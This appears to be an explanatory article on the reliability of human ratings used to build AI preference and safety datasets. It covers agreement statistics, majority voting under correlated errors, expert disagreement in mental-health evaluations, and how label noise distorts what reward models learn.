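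They then repeated the data collection twice, each time using the original guidelines and gathering 13 new ratings per pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crd-work platform, at an average of $9.50 an hour. Unlike the original study, the replications limited how many pairs each person could rate. Wong and Paritosh drew k ratings per pair from each replication, averaged them, and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13. From the single-rating value, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.946 for 13 ratings, which is very close to the measured value.

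This comparison of replications is the most direct of the three methods that Wong and Paritosh describe. It works for any kind of label and any way of combining labels, including majority votes, but it requires collecting the whole dataset at least twice. The intraclass correlation for averages, which produced the 0.950, needs only the original ratings but applies only to means of numerical scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result in expectation and can also predict the reliability of panels larger than the one in the data. Its predictions from two ratings per pair closely matched the replication results for up to 13 ratings per pair.

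The remaining method is the bootstrap, which creates artificial replications by resampling each item's existing ratings with replacement. It gave 0.953 for the original data and 0.943 for one of the new sets. Wong and Paritosh note that bootstrapping usually calls for 20 or more observations. With small panels it overstates reliability, because two artificial replications of an item draw on the same few ratings and share whatever error those ratings contain. With three ratings per item and a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the bootstrap would, by calculation, give about 0.77 instead of the correct 0.56.

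The experiment is good evidence that the formula works for averages of numerical scores, but not that the averages are correct. If the shared guidelines led people to confuse similarity with association, as with coffee and cup, both sets of averages would contain the same error.

### Reliability of what?

When a training set has one label per item, single-rater reliability is the relevant figure, even if the developer measured higher reliability on a small sample labeled by a panel. Pooled reliability is the right figure when the developer uses only the average or majority label. In 1951, the psychologist Robert Ebel made the same point about decisions based on average ratings.

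Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-rater and pooled reliability, because the former describes the labeling process and the latter describes the data people use. They acknowledge that some readers may be uneasy about raising reliability by buying more ratings instead of improving the guidelines. Reporting both figures at least shows which was done. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether scales like Landis and Koch's should apply to pooled labels.

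A pool of raters can be much more reliable than a single rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one reader's judgment of a story had an average reliability of 0.08, while the average of seven readers had 0.33. The seven-reader figure ranged from 0.62 for empathy to 0.12 for narrative complexity. The formula implies that a single reader's reliability was about 0.19 for empathy and 0.02 for narrative complexity. Averaging seven readers therefore gave a usable signal about empathy but almost none about narrative complexity, a difference that the overall average hides.

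Mixing the two units can make an automated grader look better than it is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority label of three human raters than with the individual raters. Even a mediocre grader would be expected to do so, because the majority label contains less noise. In the running example, a grader with the same 15% error rate as each human would agree with any one human on 74.5% of items and with the majority of three on 80.7%. A researcher who compared that 80.7% with the 74.5% agreement between two humans might conclude that the grader was better than a human, when it was equally good. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the mean human score as its reference, which is reasonable, but a fair comparison would score each human against the mean of the *other* humans.

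### Majority votes on binary labels

The running example's 15% error rate follows from its 74.5% agreement if errors are independent and symmetric. Under the same assumptions, any level of agreement a between two raters implies an error rate e for each of them:

$$a = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The majority of three raters is wrong if exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 6.1% in the running example. With five raters, at least three must err, and the probability falls to 2.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

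| Agreement between two raters | Error rate of one rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 18.7% | 13.3% |
| 74.5% | 15.0% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The vote split also indicates how reliable a label is. When three raters in the running example are unanimous, they are wrong 0.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, the same as a single rater, because two opposing votes cancel out. Using two raters and breaking ties with a coin toss also gives an overall error rate of 15%, but their disagreements show which labels are doubtful.

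The Spearman-Brown formula is only approximate for majority votes. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that gives the reliability of a majority vote from that of single votes. If half of the items in the running example are unsafe, kappa for a single label is 0.49. Kappa between the majority labels of two separate panels of three would be 0.77, while the formula gives 0.74. For panels of five, kappa would be 0.90, while the formula gives 0.83.

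### When a majority does worse than expected

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that this likelihood approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) examines each assumption and concludes that the promise of near-certainty is untenable. The majority-vote figures above depend on Condorcet's assumptions, plus symmetry.

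In safety work, sensitivity may be far lower than specificity, and a majority vote can then make labels less accurate on unsafe responses, where accuracy matters most. Suppose that 5% of responses are unsafe, and that each rater catches only 40% of them but correctly passes 98% of the safe ones. One rater labels 95.1% of responses correctly. The majority of five labels 96.6% correctly but catches only 32% of the unsafe responses, because each rater is more likely to miss an unsafe response than to catch it, and voting amplifies that tendency. A majority vote helps on both kinds of response only if raters are right more than half the time on each. Kontorovich and Avital (2025), in *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error*, derived limits on the error of the best possible way to combine votes when sensitivity and specificity differ. They knew of no useful earlier estimates for that case, although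 good ones existed for the case where the two are equal.

Raters also differ in skill. If one rater is wrong on 5% of items and two others are each wrong on 30%, their majority vote is wrong on 11.1%, more than twice as often as the best rater alone. Adding raters can therefore reduce accuracy if the new ones are much worse, and an average agreement figure would not show this.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who judge separately still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, and when one of these misleads one person, it will probably mislead others. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes depend on the facts of the case only through the evidence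 they all see. Raters are in much the same position. If a response cites a convincing but invented study, a hundred raters who can't look it up will be no better able to spot the invention than one.

The instructions are another shared influence. *Competency Problems* (2021) uses a simple model of dataset bias to argue that adding raters averages out their individual quirks but not the biases they share, such as those the instructions suggest. *JABER* (2026) includes the labeling interface among these shared influences. If the interface cuts off long responses, every rater misses any dangerous content at the end.

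Shared errors also distort the conversion from agreement to error rate. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) proves an identity for binary labels that does not assume independence:

P(two raters disagree) = e_A + e_B − 2 × P(both are wrong)

The more often both raters are wrong on the same item, the higher their error rates must be to produce the same rate of disagreement. If the raters' errors in the running example had a correlation of 0.2, each rater's error rate would be about 20% instead of 15%. Assuming independence would then overstate each rater's accuracy and the benefit of a majority vote.

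### The floor

The next table shows calculations of how often the majority label is wrong in three hypothetical groups of raters. Within each group, any two raters agree on 74.5% of items. In one group, all errors are independent. In another, every rater gets the same 10% of items wrong and errs independently on the rest. In the third, every rater is right on the same 49% of items and guesses on the other 51%.

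| Number of raters | Independent errors | Same 10% of items wrong | Guesses on 51% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 25.4% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 17.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 13.4% | 25.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10.0% | 25.5% |

Adding raters cannot bring the middle group's error below 10%, and it does not reduce the error of the group that guesses. A third rater per item would not reveal which group a dataset came from, because all three groups produce unanimous votes on about 62% of items. With five raters, the unanimous share would be 44% for independent errors, 45% for shared errors and 52% for guesses. A large dataset with five raters per item might therefore expose the guessing, but shared errors would be very hard to detect without a check that doesn't rely on similar raters, such as running the code or looking up the citation.

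Averages of numerical scores also contain error that adding raters cannot remove. Suppose the items have a variance of 1, an error that all raters share has a variance of 0.25, and each rater's own error has a variance of 1. The shared error in an item's score is the same for every rater, so reliability statistics count it as a real difference between items. With 13 raters, the pooled reliability would be 0.94, the same as in the WordSim replications, but only 75% of the variance in the average scores would come from real differences. Adding more raters could not raise that share above 80%.

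A model that learns to repeat these errors will look more accurate than one that avoids them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human raters, acknowledges that this problem limits every test that uses human labels as its reference. Its own test is still affected, though less than the alternatives in simulations.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

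If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²_error(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Comparing that with σ²_error/k for independent errors gives an effective number of raters:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2 a panel of any size is worth no more than five independent raters. The expression closely resembles the Spearman-Brown formula, where a high correlation between scores is good because it comes from real differences between items. Here the correlation is between errors, so a high value is bad.

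Most of the direct measurements are for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models, most of them now superseded, decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 human raters. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if they had erred independently at the same rates. They were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 model configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members.

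Kohli also estimates that panels of ten humans would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for model panels. This probably overstates the human advantage. The human votes were drawn at random from each item's 100 labels, so they are correlated only because some items are harder than others. The majority of those 100 labels also defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made does not count as an error. Human panels may well be more independent than model panels, but this estimate can't show by how much.

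The effective number describes the variance of an average and is a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. In the table above, both groups with correlated errors have an error correlation of about 0.33, so five raters are worth about 2.2 independent ones in either group. Yet the majority of five errs on 13.4% of items in one group and 25.5% in the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give the same warning about their panel of ten models, which was worth about 3.5 votes. They found that correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable, if the errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the panel.

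Their results also show that treating every vote as an independent observation can overstate statistical significance. Ten models voting on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. On one set of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in only 52%. The same mistake is easy to make with human ratings.

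### Stable averages of conflicting standards

All of this assumes that a correct label exists. When raters apply different standards, pooling can produce a highly reliable average that matches no rater's opinion. For example, if half of all raters would give a blunt medical answer a 1 for its tone and the other half would give it a 5 for its accuracy, the average approaches 3 as the panel grows, although no rater thinks the answer deserves a 3.

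Majority votes create a different problem. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two sentences in a hate-speech dataset that contain the same phrase but go to different raters. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group do not, so the sentences get opposite labels. For a model trained on these labels, the difference is random noise, even though every rater may have been consistent. The deflecting responses in the DICES dataset, which some raters called safe and others unsafe, could easily produce the same noise. If 40% of raters consider deflection unsafe, random panels of three will label 35% of such responses unsafe, and panels of five will label 32%.

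A panel of 101 raters would label only about 2% of those responses unsafe. The labels would be almost perfectly consistent, but the view of 40% of the raters would nearly disappear from the data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that majority voting may override defensible minority interpretations. The individual ratings would preserve the disagreement, but users cannot recover it from a dataset that publishes only the majority label.

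## How well raters agree on preferences and on safety

Published agreement rates for preference and safety labels commonly fall between 60% and 90%, and the running example's 74.5% is near the middle of that range. The figures are hard to compare because one paper measures agreement between two contractors, another between a contractor and a researcher, and a third between people and language models.

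### Preference labels

The best-known agreement figures come from four papers that shaped how developers collect preference data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on contractors' choices between pairs of summaries (*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues described Anthropic's early preference data (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected votes on models' answers to 80 two-turn questions (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

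| Data | Who was compared | Agreement | Labels on most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | Contractor and researcher | 77% | One |
| OpenAI summarization | Two researchers | 73% | One |
| InstructGPT | Two contractors who labeled training data | 73% | One |
| InstructGPT | Two contractors who labeled none of it | 77% | Several, to measure agreement |
| Anthropic | Crowd worker and researcher | About 63% | One |
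| MT-Bench | Two people, ties included | 63% | Several |
| MT-Bench | Two people, clear choices only | 81% | Several |

Researchers are not obviously a better standard than contractors. In the summarization work, contractors agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other, although the margins of error overlap.

Ouyang and colleagues said they used one label because of cost. Their contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so misplacing one response can repeat the same mistake in up to eight of them. In Anthropic's data, the crowd worker chatting with the model picked the better of two replies at each turn, and that choice was the only label.

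Bai and colleagues called their 63% agreement poor. Some of the disagreement may be because a researcher who reads a conversation afterward doesn't know what the worker wanted from it. The responses in each pair may also have been closer in quality than in OpenAI's data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters who share the same rewards agree on about 77% of pairs if the better response's reward is 1.9 higher, and on about 63% if it is 1.1 higher. Harder pairs could explain the whole difference between OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's, even if the raters were equally careful.

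In MT-Bench, the rate at which two people agree is 18 points lower when a tie counts as a third possible answer than when only votes for A or B are counted. An agreement rate for preferences therefore means little without an explanation of how ties were counted.

Recent figures vary just as widely. The single-rater coefficients from 2026 quoted earlier were 0.571 for a rubric grade and 0.08 for a story's psychological depth, so reliability probably depends more on the type of judgment than on the year.

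### The same rater, asked twice

Two people can disagree because one of them slipped or because they hold different standards. Showing one person the same item twice helps to separate these causes. If every error in the running example is a slip, a rater will repeat his or her own earlier label on 74.5% of items, the same rate as with another rater. If every error comes from a fixed habit, the figure will be 100%. (Both figures are calculations.)

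Few preference datasets can show whether raters agree with themselves, because raters rarely see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close, PRISM and PluriHarms, both with scores on a 100-point scale. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find matching prompts, then compared the scores each person had given to those prompts.

The clearest results come from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Scores for the two wordings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 comparisons, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Three pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers themselves decided which prompts were equivalent. In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of people gave inconsistent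 scores to reworded prompts.

The repeats in PRISM are harder to interpret. Of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues report an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to differ by nearly 60 points on average. But the average gap was 35 points in the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical exchanges. One of these figures probably describes a different set of pairs.

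Those 44 exact repeats are more useful as examples than as a measure of how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for a gap of 15 points or more. The researchers judged that in 25 of them the rater had nothing to form an opinion about, as with the greeting described earlier. Another 14 had two reasonable readings. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can look either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and in one the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

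Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily right. The remaining raters gave higher harm scores, perhaps partly because someone who scores almost every prompt above 90 has little room for a 15-point gap between scores. The excluded raters may have been careless, or they may have used more of the scale. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

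Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing for order effects by varying the order of presentation and seeing whether the preference changes, but their main experiments cover only repeats and rewording.

Fatigue and distress are also still at the stage of a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user immediately. Suppose a fraction f of labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of picking the comforting response by δ. The observed preference is then

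$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p_0 is the chance without strain. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the comforting response gains 3 percentage points. Adding raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because it is part of the average. Shared conditions could also make raters' errors correlated. By the formula for the effective number of raters, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be worth only about 48 independent ones.

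All these values are illustrative. The evidence that data work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when. Developers rarely publish such records, but a developer that has them could run the test without collecting new labels. If raters' choices stay stable over a session, after allowing for topic and instructions, the hypothesis loses much of its support.

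### Safety labels

Two or three labels per item are too few to show how divided people are about a particular conversation. DICES, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*, is an exception, with 123 raters per conversation in the part discussed earlier. With that many raters, the share of people who consider a conversation unsafe has a margin of error of at most 9 percentage points. If 60% of people call a conversation unsafe, two raters agree only 52% of the time, and a single label has a 40% chance of recording it as safe.

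Raters in DICES disagreed partly along demographic lines, so the makeup of the panel affects the labels. In PluriHarms, a rater's background did not predict how consistent the rater was. These findings are compatible because background may influence which standard a rater applies without affecting how consistently the rater applies it.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten raters per item to check a safety benchmark built from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings. Each rater saw a rule and a text and decided whether the text broke the rule. Individual raters matched the benchmark's label 88.1% of the time on simple requests and 82.8% on requests that hid the violation in a professional setting. They matched it only 72.6% of the time on model responses, which the researchers had deliberately placed near the limits of the rules. The majority vote of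 the ten raters matched the label on 82.7% of these responses, with five-five ties counted as misses.

None of these figures is a rate of agreement between people. Five language models set the labels, and Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of the models agreed. Calculation shows that the two figures for responses are compatible with two raters agreeing anywhere from about 59% to 87% of the time.

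If each rater independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, the majority of ten would match on about 89% of responses, but the observed figure is lower. The shortfall suggests that on some of the 260 sampled responses, people tended to disagree with the models or were evenly divided. In those cases the models may be wrong, the people may be wrong, or the rule may be unclear, and adding raters would not settle which.

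Clinical training does not guarantee higher agreement. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to conversations about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Under the running example's assumptions, each clinician's error rate would be 13% to 18%.

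OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but its post does not include the label frequencies needed to judge that. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if clinicians called half of the responses undesirable, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called a fifth undesirable. The conversations were chosen to be challenging, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the study of three psychiatrists mentioned earlier, looks more closely at why experts disagree. The team wrote 90 prompts covering risks such as suicide, delusions and eating disorders, at three levels of severity and three of directness. Four models, all now superseded, answered every prompt, giving 360 responses. To calibrate their ratings, the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the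 scales and discussing practice cases. Each then scored all 360 responses alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written them.

| Scale | One psychiatrist, ICC(2,1) | Average of three, ICC(2,k) | Krippendorff's alpha | Average scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
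| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

All eight single-rater figures are "poor" by Cicchetti's guidelines, and averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises none of them above "fair". Pooling the eight scales gives an ICC(2,1) of 0.269, compared with an average of 0.21 for the separate scales. The pooled figure is higher than six of the eight separate ones, probably because pooling counts differences between scales as differences between items.

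The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to people with hallucinations, where their scores were on average 0.602 points from the mean of the three. Suicidal thoughts came next at 0.598, then self-harm at 0.566, and delusions at 0.564. ADHD was lowest at 0.461. The paper's text lists suicide and self-harm first, but its table does not. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest. Much of every figure comes from differences between the psychiatrists' average scores, which alone would produce a distance of about 0.33.

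Disagreement also varied by model, and the pattern differed between scales. GPT-5's responses produced the most disagreement about boundaries, at 0.921, but the least about the severity of harm, at 0.370. Evaluators who measure reliability on one model's responses therefore can't assume that it will be the same for another's.

#### Opposed rankings or different averages?

Four of the alphas are negative. Alpha can be negative simply because some raters are stricter than others, as in the earlier example of two raters with a constant offset. With three raters and squared distances, this happens when the variance of the raters' averages is more than three times the item variance. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alphas to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low, but the ICCs are evidence against this. ICC(2,1) is positive only if the raters'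 scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together, and for boundaries its 95% interval runs from 0.051 to 0.123.

The psychiatrists differed in severity by far the most on boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). The paper also reports that C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses (96%) that A scored 4. But at C's overall rate, about 157 of those 170 would have received a 2 even if the two psychiatrists' scores were unrelated.

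Differences between the psychiatrists' average scores explain only part of the disagreement. A rough calculation from the published averages and score distributions suggests that subtracting each psychiatrist's average would raise the reliability for boundaries from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.3. That is still poor, though reliability is bound to be low when one rater gives nearly every response the same score.

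#### Which way the harm scales run

The paper is inconsistent about whether higher scores on its two harm scales mean more harm or less. In the rubric, which the psychiatrists saw beside every response, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely. In the results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more harmful. They conclude that C, who gave the highest scores on both scales, saw the responses as more dangerous as well as less helpful.

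Higher harm scores almost certainly mean less harm, as the rubric states. The average scores run from 3.94 to 4.78, so if high scores meant danger, all three psychiatrists would have found typical responses from mainstream chatbots very likely to cause grave harm. C therefore found the responses less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, but was the strictest about empathy and disclaimers. Since C was not strict on every measure, any claim that C's scores reflect one coherent outlook needs support other than general strictness.

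#### What the interviews add

After the scoring, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat. C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the response included an explicit reminder that the model was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied on boundaries if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

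This is good evidence that the psychiatrists applied different standards, and it explains the scores on boundaries well. Jafari and colleagues go further and argue that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement, because it did not come from confusion about the rubric. They add that longer discussion might only make the psychiatrists conform to one another.

The rubric seems to be part of the problem. A score of 4 for boundaries requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted, while a 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI meets half of each description, so A's 4 and C's 2 are both defensible. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have produced much higher agreement.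 The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would have been visible.

The interviews cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so slips cannot be separated from other causes of disagreement. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so it is also hard to tell a clinical philosophy from a personal habit.

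#### Would a larger panel help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging ratings nor adding raters can resolve this kind of disagreement. They are right in one sense, since more psychiatrists would not bring A and C closer together. They propose instead that experts state their outlook before rating, so that users of the data can separate ratings made by different standards.

A larger panel would make the average rating stable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average with a reliability of 0.8 would require about 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries, if new members were drawn at random from the same population as the first three. A stable average would show how psychiatrists in general view a response, but it would not provide a single defensible clinical standard. Paying for 42 psychiatrists to rate boundaries would also be hard to justify when rewriting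 the question might achieve more.

### Where agreement is higher

Other safety studies report much better agreement. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested AI agents that operate a phone, at moments when the next tap could make a payment or expose private data. Two experts independently labeled each proposed action as safe, unsafe or useless. Before any discussion, they agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions, with a kappa of 0.781, and on 85.0% of 40 borderline ones, with a kappa of 0.748. The two experts who labeled responses for SalamahBench agreed about as well when they sorted the responses into safe and unsafe.

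The task explains much of the difference from the psychiatrists. A written protocol set out what the phone agent could do without asking the user, and the experts had to judge whether an action stayed within those limits, not how good it was. The actions also varied, since they came from eight agents of very different ability and were divided fairly evenly among the three labels. The psychiatrists scored mostly decent responses, on scales where many averages were close to 4, and less variation between items lowers reliability.

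A written rule alone does not ensure reliable ratings. The raters in Zhao and colleagues' check also had a specific rule, but individually they matched the label on only 72.6% of responses. They had to interpret regulatory language in borderline text, which takes more judgment than deciding whether an agent pressed the payment button. They were also crowd workers, while Tang and colleagues used two people from the same profession, who may share assumptions as well as skill.

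*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher figures on a task closer to the psychiatrists'. Ten experts scored 4,000 items from a benchmark of students' questions to AI models, using five-point scales for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the individual student. The ICCs were 0.82 to 0.86 for the separate scales and 0.87 for the average of the three. The results table does not label these as single-rater or pooled figures. If they are for the average of all ten experts, the reliability of one expert was only 0.31 to 0.40. In that case, most of the apparent gap between the studies would come from the number of raters averaged, since the average of ten psychiatrists with the overall single-rater reliability of 0.269 would reach 0.79.

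If the ICCs instead describe a single expert, Jia and colleagues' raters really did agree far more than the psychiatrists. This may be because the benchmark includes a profile of each student, with their age, emotional state and recent school results. The psychiatrists had only the text of a prompt, and B pointed out that each of them might be imagining a different person writing it.

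## How label errors change what a reward model learns

A reward model fits mistaken labels along with correct ones because nothing in the data marks them as mistakes. Random mistakes mostly shrink the reward gaps the model learns between responses and slow that learning. Mistakes that raters share do more damage because the model learns them as part of the reward, and later training pushes the language model toward the responses they favor.

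### Smaller gaps

If a rater chose response w over response l, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(w) - r(l))}}$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the rewards to lower the average loss. If a share P of raters choose A over B, the average is lowest when the model predicts exactly P, which requires a gap of

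$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

This quantity is the log-odds of P. It is 0 for an even split and grows without limit as raters approach unanimity.

Now suppose random errors flip each label with probability e. The labels in favor of A then consist of unflipped choices of A and flipped choices of B:

$$Q = (1 - e)P + e(1 - P) = e + (1 - 2e)P$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this model of preference noise and points out that flips bias what a model learns because they change the log-odds. The table gives the calculated effect at the running example's flip rate of 15%.

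| True share preferring A | True gap | Observed share | Learned gap | Part of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57.0% | 0.28 | 70% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67.5% | 0.73 | 67% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81.5% | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 37% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 85.0% | 1.73 | Close to none |

Large score gaps shrink the most, and no learned gap can exceed 1.73, because 15% of the labels are wrong even when the right answer is obvious. The model therefore loses much of the difference between a bad response and a terrible one. If raters would reject one response 95% of the time and another 99% of the time against the same alternative, the second should score 1.65 lower, but the model learns a difference of only 0.20.

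A 15% flip rate is equivalent to guessing on 30% of pairs, since half of all guesses are right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who guesses like this and another whose inattention multiplies every reward gap by a constant between 0 and 1. If the constant is 0.7, a gap of 0.41 again becomes 0.28, but a gap of 2.94 falls only to 2.06, and there is no ceiling. The inattentive rater errs most often on close pairs, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes as more realistic than a uniform flip rate. This pattern is plausible for honest misjudgments, but less so for misclicks and guesses, which also affect easy pairs. Pairs with an obvious answer can be used to tell the two patterns apart, because only a uniform flip rate predicts many mistakes on them.

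The flip rate may also depend on the order of the responses. If raters err 5% of the time when the better response comes first and 25% when it comes second, shuffling the order gives an overall flip rate of 15%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that these asymmetric flips can be treated as symmetric, because any pair can be written in either order. Shuffling does not correct errors that favor a type of response, such as the longer one.

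### When the ranking survives

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the best response the same. Randomly flipping each label with probability e preserves the majority's choice on every pair as long as e is below 0.5. If raters also compare every pair of responses equally often, and there are enough labels, the learned ranking follows each response's average win rate, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Flips change a win rate of w to e + (1 − 2e)w, so the whole ranking stays the same.

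Real preference data is far less balanced. Sun and colleagues note that a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to rank most responses indirectly. Suppose A's true reward is 4.6 above C's, B's is 2 above D's, and D's is 2 above C's, which makes A better than B by 0.6. Raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. If 15% of labels are flipped, the learned gap between A and C shrinks from 4.6 to 1.68, and each gap of 2 shrinks to 1.19. The model then places A 1.68 above C but B 2.38 above C, so it ranks B over A however many labels it gets. A real reward model estimates rewards from the text instead of storing one for each response, but label errors would still shrink wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones.

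The ranking can also change if some prompts are harder to label than others. Suppose careful raters prefer cautious answers to questions about drug interactions, by a gap of 2, and direct answers to trivia questions, by a gap of 1. The pairs are split evenly between the two topics, and the reward model can only score caution the same way on both. With clean labels, cautious answers win 57% of comparisons and the model rewards caution. If raters flip 35% of the labels on drug interactions but only 5% of those on trivia, cautious answers win 45% and the model penalizes caution. The noise reduces the influence of the difficult prompts, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

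### The cost in data

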